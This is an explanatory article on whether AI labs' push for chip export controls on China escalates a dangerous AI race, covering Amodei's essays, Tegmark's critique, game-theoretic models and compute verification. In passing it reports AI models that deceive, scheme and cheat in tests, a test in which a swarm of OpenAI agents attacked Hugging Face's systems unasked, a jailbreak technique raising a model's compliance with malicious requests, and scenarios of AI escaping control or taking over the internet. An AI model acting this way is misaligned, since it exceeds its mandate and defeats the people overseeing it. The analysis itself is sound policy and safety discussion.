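# Do AI Labs' China Controls Escalate a Dangerous Race? The Dispute Among AI Safety Researchers

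## What AI labs ask Washington to deny China, and who disagrees

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some AI labs, the companies that train the leading models, want Washington to go further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for tighter chip limits, action against Chinese firms that copy American models, and an end to Chinese use of restricted chips in other countries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says these controls protect democracies and leave more time to make AI safe. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI under human control, doubt this. The physicist Max Tegmark believes pursuing a lead draws both countries into a "suicide race". Others want both the chip limits and a halt to AI development.

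### How the controls work, and why they target chips

An export control is a government rule that forbids a sale abroad or makes the seller get a licence first. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for AI chips, mostly by setting performance limits. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes how those rules applied to three chips from the American designer Nvidia. China could never legally buy the H100. It could buy the H800 under the first rules of 2022, until an October 2023 update banned those sales. The H20, which is less efficient for training models but better at running them, was still on sale when he wrote, and he wanted it banned as well.

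Limits on chipmaking equipment target China's ability to produce its own chips. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026), Chinese manufacturers have no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

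Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips despite the controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The law also covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The bureau also restricts access to AI models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline within days of its release, as Schneider (2026) recounted in *Emergency Pod*.

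Chips matter because training a modern AI model means running a vast calculation on thousands of them. Researchers call this processing power "compute". Models improve smoothly across many tasks as compute increases, a pattern that Amodei and his co-founders helped document when they worked at OpenAI. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower these costs, so a method that doubled efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Labs spend the savings on smarter models, which is why Amodei thinks a cheap Chinese model does not weaken the case for controls. Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run, and so how much work it can get from them.

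### Amodei's case from 2024 to May 2026

The argument was at first about dictatorship. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. He thought it would also help propagandists and secret police, so democracies needed the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived. By this he meant systems that outdo Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies.

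To get there, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy, much as the Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet Union fell. He called the plan his current guess. He did not discuss the danger of AI escaping human control in this passage.

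Three months later, Amodei had to defend the part about chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects at a lower cost, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Amodei denied that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly owned some 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and he did not believe the controls were ever meant to stop purchases of that size. He said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

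From this he drew two possible worlds. If China gets millions of chips, the world is "bipolar": both countries have powerful AI, and China, which has a large industrial base, may pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China does not get them, the world is "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies have such systems. Amodei was unsure how long that would last, but a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help to build better AI. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. On this argument, controls that delay China by a few years decide the outcome only if powerful AI arrives within those years.

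Amodei added a safety argument for the controls in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote at length about models that deceive, scheme and cheat in tests, and he considered loss of control a real risk, though not an inevitable or even a probable one. He also thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build the same thing almost as fast if one held back, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if all the democracies held back. The one way he saw to moderate the pace a little was to deny China chips and chipmaking tools for a few years, which would give the democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building more carefully. He therefore asked Washington not to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and compared doing so to selling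 nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He called withholding them perhaps the most important single action available.

In May 2026 Anthropic turned this argument into policy proposals. It estimated that American labs led Chinese ones by "at least several months", a small lead given how much more compute the United States had. It attributed the narrow gap to Chinese labs' use of restricted chips, smuggled in or rented abroad, and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese labs did this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wrote that shutting off both workarounds might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that abilities American labs released in 2028 would then not reach China until 2029 or 2030.

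The company asked for tighter rules on chips, equipment and foreign data centres, and more money to enforce them. It wanted a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and help for American labs to detect the attacks and share what they learn. It also urged the government to keep promoting American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers would have fewer chances to enter those markets.

Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best with the United States far ahead. Its evidence that Chinese labs take less care includes a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.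 The test has no bearing on whether American labs would use a longer lead for safety.

In the paper, Anthropic says the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, but a few paragraphs later it calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". In July the company again urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

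### The change of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reversed his January view on slowing down, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with human wishes, could take over the entire internet.

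He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. "Pacing", as he uses the word, does not stop training. It holds back the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and he proposed it in three steps:

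1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

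Amodei did not change his position on chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asks the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The article's title summarises the Chinese reply. Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point, those projects could pull ahead, which Amodei believes would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

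Together with Anthropic's figures from May, this rule explains why he wants both slower AI and tighter controls. A lead of several months allows a slowdown of several months, but the extra year or two he hopes for requires roughly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic had asked Washington to secure.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. His requests concerning China amounted to three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier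 Essay*.

The other labs have joined him on some of this. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed pacing on the day the September essay appeared. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days before. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation attacks. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan supported export controls to protect the American lead, but gave more room to winning other countries over to American AI. Anthropic asks for that too, but puts the restrictions first.

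### Two camps, and the people who fit neither

In October 2024, Tegmark answered Amodei's first essay with *The AGI Entente Delusion*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He traced the entente to Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and called it flawed on US national security grounds, regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics.

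Tegmark has since divided the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that AI far beyond human ability is coming anyway, often because of China, and that their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B opposes racing because it thinks the result would be uncontrollable or would strip people of power. Tegmark tells the camps apart by who signed two public statements. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction. When Tegmark offered the heads of the leading American labs a 2025 statement against superintelligence, none of them signed. He says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding safety standards.

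The division reflects a real disagreement about whether anyone should be building superintelligence now, but it is a poor guide to who wants chip controls. Amodei now asks for binding law, which already makes the division less clear, and several of his critics would keep chips from China for their own reasons.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is one of them. He faults Anthropic for racing to superintelligence and finds its safety standards "woefully inadequate", yet supports all three of Amodei's China bills. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further on both counts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seems set on racing regardless,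 and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to hold China back. His group thinks that safety needs many years, far more than any American lead could provide. By Tegmark's test he belongs in Camp B, though his fallback resembles the entente strategy.

Others treat restrictions as something to bargain with. The law professor Peter Salib expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes that the United States use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a pacing deal that binds both sides. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) measures the American advantage by compute, at about nine to one, instead of in months, and concludes that it is large enough for the country to slow down.

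Others distrust the premise about China. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not specify which abilities China would lead in or how a better model would produce military domination. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, is harsher. It likens the 2028 paper and Amodei's essays to religious doctrine, held with a confidence that the facts do not support.

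## Whether seeking a lead over China starts a race that both sides lose

Amodei and Tegmark both think AGI could escape human control, but they disagree about what happens when one country tries to build it first. Amodei expects a lead to give the democracies time to be careful. Tegmark expects that seeking a lead will make China hurry too, until neither side takes enough care.

### Tegmark's suicide race

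Tegmark's October 2024 reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, started from the premise that people will build AGI before they learn to control it. Engineers were building thinking machines without understanding brains, he wrote, just as they had built aeroplanes before they could build mechanical birds. He said most alignment work taught language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, code tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

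His next premise is that if the West pursues the entente, this "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same and that both will then cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control what the two countries are racing to build, both lose as soon as either one finishes.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, pointed to several sketches of one. One commenter proposed his own plan, which was to train models on examples of human values before they become capable enough to fool their evaluators. Tegmark replied that this plan contained no proofs or even numerical limits on the risk. His essay gave no evidence for its premise about China. In the comments, he added that China's leaders seemed more worried about extinction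 from AI than Western leaders. If true, this is a reason to doubt that they would join a race they thought suicidal.

### Tool AI and the objections to it

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and the AI for medical research that had just won a Nobel Prize. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their products met them. Regulators already set numerical limits, such as requiring a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failure per hour. Companies could not sell AGI until someone could give a similar guarantee, and the rules would also cover the development of systems that might prove uncontrollable.

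He thinks this could begin without a treaty. A government that lets a company build uncontrollable AGI gives up its own power, so Washington and Beijing each have a selfish reason to forbid it at home. Once both had banned it, they could press other countries to do the same.

Several commenters thought the term "tool AI" was too broad. People expect a tool, like a hammer, to do nothing unasked, but Tegmark's definition admits any agent that someone can control, so the proposal seemed to amount to "build AI safely." Tegmark answered that companies would bear the burden of proof, and AI without a guarantee would not qualify. Another commenter said that a controllable assistant could still help someone build AGI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. A third asked about o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model.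 Nobody could give numerical guarantees for it, so a country that applied the standard strictly might have to abandon that line of research and fall behind. AI agents now do much of the labs' engineering, which makes this objection harder to answer.

One commenter, Akash, agreed that the United States should avoid provoking a race, but asked what it should do if strong evidence showed that China was pursuing AGI as fast as possible, with worse safety plans. Tegmark answered that each country would hold back out of self-interest, and that leaders had not yet done so because they did not understand the payoffs. He did not say what to do about a government that understands the argument and rejects it.

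### A worked example

A small invented example helps to locate the disagreement. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything. The United States and China each choose to race or to hold back:

- If both hold, each gets 0.
- If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets +10 and the other gets −10.
- If both race and control is kept, either could win, so each expects 0.
- If anyone loses control, both get −100.

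Let *p* be the risk of losing control when one country races, and *q* the risk when both do. Racing alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to a country, and holding back while the other races is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. If both race, the outcome is worth −100*q* to each.

| *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding while the other races | Both racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | Race, whatever the other does |
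| 20% | 25% | −12 | −28 | −25 | Do what the other does |
| 20% | 40% | −12 | −28 | −40 | Hold, whatever the other does |

If the risk is 5% when one country races and 8% when both do, a country that races alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than the 0 it would get by holding. If its rival is already racing, it expects −8 from joining in and −14.5 from holding. Both therefore race and expect −8 each, although both would get 0 if neither raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

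If the risk is 20% when one country races and 25% when both do, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0.8 × (−10) − 0.2 × 100 = −28, slightly worse than the −25 from joining in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. In their table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. They think agreement is possible because neither state gains by breaking it as long as it believes the other will keep it.

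When *q* rises to 40%, the expected loss is 40 from joining a race and 28 from holding, so holding is better even against a rival that races. This is Tegmark's case, and the answer to Akash's question is then that the United States should hold, even though it should still expect a loss of 28. A country in that position would still want to slow its rival down, so someone can both oppose racing and favour keeping chips from China.

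What each government believes matters as much as the true risks. If Washington believed the last row and Beijing the first, the United States would hold and China would race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar outcome in a model where one state is ahead. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If both think the harm of catastrophe would far outweigh the value of victory, both pause. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. This result helps Anthropic's case for a lead, even though two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which wants a ban on superintelligence.

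### Whether a lead buys safety

The example treats the risks as fixed. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and says the danger depends on how developers build and test their systems. Anthropic in effect argues that a lead lowers *q*, because the leader can be more careful.

Suppose a large lead cuts *q* from 40% to 25%. If the race was going to happen anyway, each country's expected result improves from −40 to −25. If both countries were holding back and the bid for a lead started the race, each country's expected result falls from 0 to −25. Anthropic could therefore be right that a large lead is safer than a small one, even if its critics are right that pursuing a large lead makes everyone less safe.

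*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead affects safety when several teams are already racing. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

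When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to catch up, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team gains nothing by catching up. If the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by undercutting it. Doubling the lead would make the leader completely safe, while doubling the enmity instead would cut its safety to 0.3 and raise the chance of disaster to 70%.

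Export controls could plausibly increase both the lead and the enmity, and the formula does not show which effect is larger. It also leaves out the choice Tegmark cares about, because every team in the model is already racing.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes ChinAI, cites this paper to question whether a large American lead would make AI safer. But the passage he quotes is about how adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. It doesn't address the size of the lead, and the paper supports Anthropic's position on that question.

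Katzke and Futerman have a better objection, which is that a large lead could provoke an attack. If superintelligence would let one country overpower every other military, a nuclear-armed rival might strike data centres before the leader finished. They see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival has not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then there is no reason to race it.
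- The leader hides the project, which is unlikely for something so large.
- The rival thinks it can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, since a rival that can steal the work keeps up, while one that cannot has more reason to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over AI research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

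A leader also has to use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took Washington's interest in safety for granted, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model. That is some evidence that the company would slow down for safety, but one delay is weak evidence of how it would use a lead of a year or two.

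Ordinary precautions may not require a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the United States has about ten times China's compute. On those figures, a longer lead would matter mainly for slowing AI development substantially.

### Lasting authoritarian rule or loss of control

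Some of the disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in which the state can see everything anyone does. In the comments under Tegmark's essay, one reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he sees a 50–75% chance of lasting authoritarian rule if nobody acts to prevent it.

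Another reader noticed that the two dangers are connected, since a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if people keep control of the AI. Two people might agree that lasting authoritarian rule has a 60% chance if control is kept. If one thinks control has an 80% chance of lasting and the other gives it 20%, they would put the overall chance of such rule at 48% and 12%. They could then want opposite policies even if they agreed completely about the Chinese Communist Party.

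The result also depends on how bad each outcome would be. The worked example values losing the race at −10. Suppose the value is −60 instead, because losing means permanent dictatorship, and keep the risks of losing control from Tegmark's case, 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. Holding while the other country races is then worth 0.8 × (−60) − 0.2 × 100 = −68. If both race and control is kept, each country has an even chance of +10 or −60, an average of −25, so joining the race is worth 0.6 × (−25) − 0.4 × 100 = −55. A country would therefore join a race its rival had started but would still hold if the rival held, which makes Tegmark's case a trust dilemma.

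Tegmark answered that building AGI without a way to control it would be crazy even for someone who feared dictatorship much more than extinction. He thought both countries could keep improving tool AI, and nuclear deterrence would still discourage either from trying to conquer the other. Katzke and Futerman add that an American victory might not save democracy, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country.

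### Ding's doubts about how soon a lead would matter

Ding questions how much a lead would be worth. He says people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that AGI is two years away. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 had slipped to 2028 by the time of Anthropic's May paper. Ding objects more strongly to Anthropic's claim that a military could field new AI abilities "in weeks, not years". He has studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's support for "weeks" is a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, and Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

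He also doubts that China would be quicker to put AI to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he has found that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and later controls would no longer affect it. There would also be less reason to race. If the prize in the worked example is cut from 10 to 2, racing alone is worthwhile only when the risk of losing control is below about 2%, compared with about 9% before.

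A reader of the newsletter complained that Ding gave only a sentence to the possibility of AI improving itself. That complaint looks stronger after the speed-up that Amodei described in September. Ding's history is still good evidence about how slowly armies and companies change, but it is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because an AI that escapes can act without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

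### Whether China has raced in response

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race might itself encourage corner-cutting and conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, compares that story with Chinese policy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the computing power that a state AGI project would need. Zhipu AI, a leading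 Chinese lab, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money, which may help explain the low spending elsewhere. The controls may therefore be one reason China is not racing.

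A Chinese reaction to the controls is most likely to appear in the country's drive to make its own chips. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its chip fund and its Made in China 2025 programme years before the controls, so the controls did not start that effort, though they may have strengthened it. In July 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan.

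So after four years of controls, China is not visibly racing to build superintelligence. So far, that counts against both Tegmark's "virtually guarantees" and the claim that China is racing whatever America does. But Washington imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to separate China's reaction to the controls from its reaction to the technology. American policy has also wavered. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington later let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They still worry that China could feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

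There is a little direct evidence that talk of a race does harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The participant was objecting to America's declared aim, which Washington could change without selling China more chips.

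## Chip controls as a safety tool, and whether they help or block talks with China

Halting the race would require a way to enforce the halt, and many safety researchers think chips offer one. Governments cannot easily find out who knows a better training method, but they can find out who owns 100,000 specialised processors. These researchers want to control chips so that limits on AI can bind every country, including the United States, whereas Anthropic wants to keep China behind. For now, people with either aim can support the same laws.

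### What makes compute governable

The standard account of compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. They compare computing power with the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, and find four properties that make it easier to regulate:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
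- It is excludable. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- It is countable, so officials can add up a country's chips and estimate how much calculation they can do.
- Few firms make it. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

A government can use these properties to see who is building what, direct computing power towards some users and away from others, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control, and that better algorithms will gradually let fewer chips do the same work.

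Export controls rely mainly on the ability to deny buyers chips and the small number of suppliers. An international halt would also require counting the chips in every country. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

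A rough calculation shows why the treaty could leave small clusters alone. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would take about a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore a university's small cluster but would have to notice a thousand missing chips. The paper concedes that better training methods would weaken the limit and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

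Every smuggled or uncounted chip makes such a treaty harder to enforce, so people who reject racing have a reason to support tighter controls. But the treaty would open American data centres to monitoring, which no export control requires.

### How far the controls bind

Anthropic puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by the total processing performance of the chips each company will make. These figures match a comparison of the two companies' product plans by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. The percentage would halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed the same, so the drop does not mean that Huawei will make less. Anthropic adds that Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, so China has to match more than Nvidia's output.

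Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how well the current restrictions work. It counts the compute each country can use, wherever the chips were made.

Huawei makes so few chips that if Chinese companies smuggled or rented chips equal to 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would double what Huawei can supply. In November 2026 the US extended its controls to chips used remotely through data centres in other countries, under an interim rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting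 GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, unless the final user is an American company. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

Chip limits are less effective against distillation, because a lab that copies a model benefits from computing that an American lab has already paid for. Anthropic says Chinese labs still need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so tighter limits would help a little.

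Some critics think the controls have backfired. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They suggest that the controls forced China to build cheaper models, which its labs then gave away. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But those figures measure popularity, which depends partly on price, and smuggling and distillation could also have narrowed the gap. Anthropic answers that efficient methods don't replace compute, since labs need compute to run the experiments that discover them.

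The same critics often say that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than China's own, partly tested this claim. If the controls were driving the push for self-sufficiency, relaxing them somewhat should have weakened it. But Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying the H200 so that they would use Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected this, because Beijing had already signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products. The controls may still have added urgency, and China has good reason to distrust an offer to restore access it has already lost once. But selling China more chips now would probably not persuade Beijing to stop making its own.

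### Trading the controls for an agreement

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to use restrictions as a bargaining tool. The exchange proposed in their October 2026 article, whose title ends with "Trade Throttling for Pacing", depends on what each side expects to happen without a deal. Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject permanent second place, so they want the United States to offer a deal that slows both countries and to threaten to throttle China if it refuses.

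Some invented scores show what this requires. Suppose China's leaders value each outcome as follows:

| Outcome for China | Value |
|---|---|
| No deal, no throttling | 50 |
| A deal that slows both countries, with throttling lifted | 40 |
| No deal, with throttling | 30 |
| A deal that slows both countries, with throttling kept | 25 |
| A deal that fixes China in second place | 20 |

China prefers to carry on if there is no throttling. Under throttling, it accepts the deal that slows both countries, because the deal gives it 40 and carrying on gives it 30, but it still refuses permanent second place. It also refuses the deal if the United States will keep throttling afterward. The threat of throttling therefore works only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out and would withdraw it in return for an agreement.

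Salib and Goldstein disagree on this point with Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they can slow China down, but Washington can't offer to lift them in exchange for China's agreement and would have to offer something else. Amodei has a reason to keep them, since lifting them would give up the lead that he thinks makes a slowdown safe.

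Leverage is also useful only to a government that wants a deal. The Biden administration did not impose the chip controls to obtain a joint pause, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump appeared to have received nothing from China for allowing H200 sales. China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that offering mid-range chips would win few concessions. The best chips may give the US more leverage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But China could respond to an American threat with one of its own, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products.

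### Checking that both sides comply

Neither government would slow down on the other's word. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, group the possible checks by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. The main ones are:

| Method | What it could reveal | Cooperation needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, energy data and spying | Large secret data centres | None | Cannot easily show what the chips are doing |
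| Inspecting chip factories and sales records | Chips missing from the official count | Access to factories and records | May miss chips made before the count began |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | Regular access for foreigners | Could expose commercial and military secrets |
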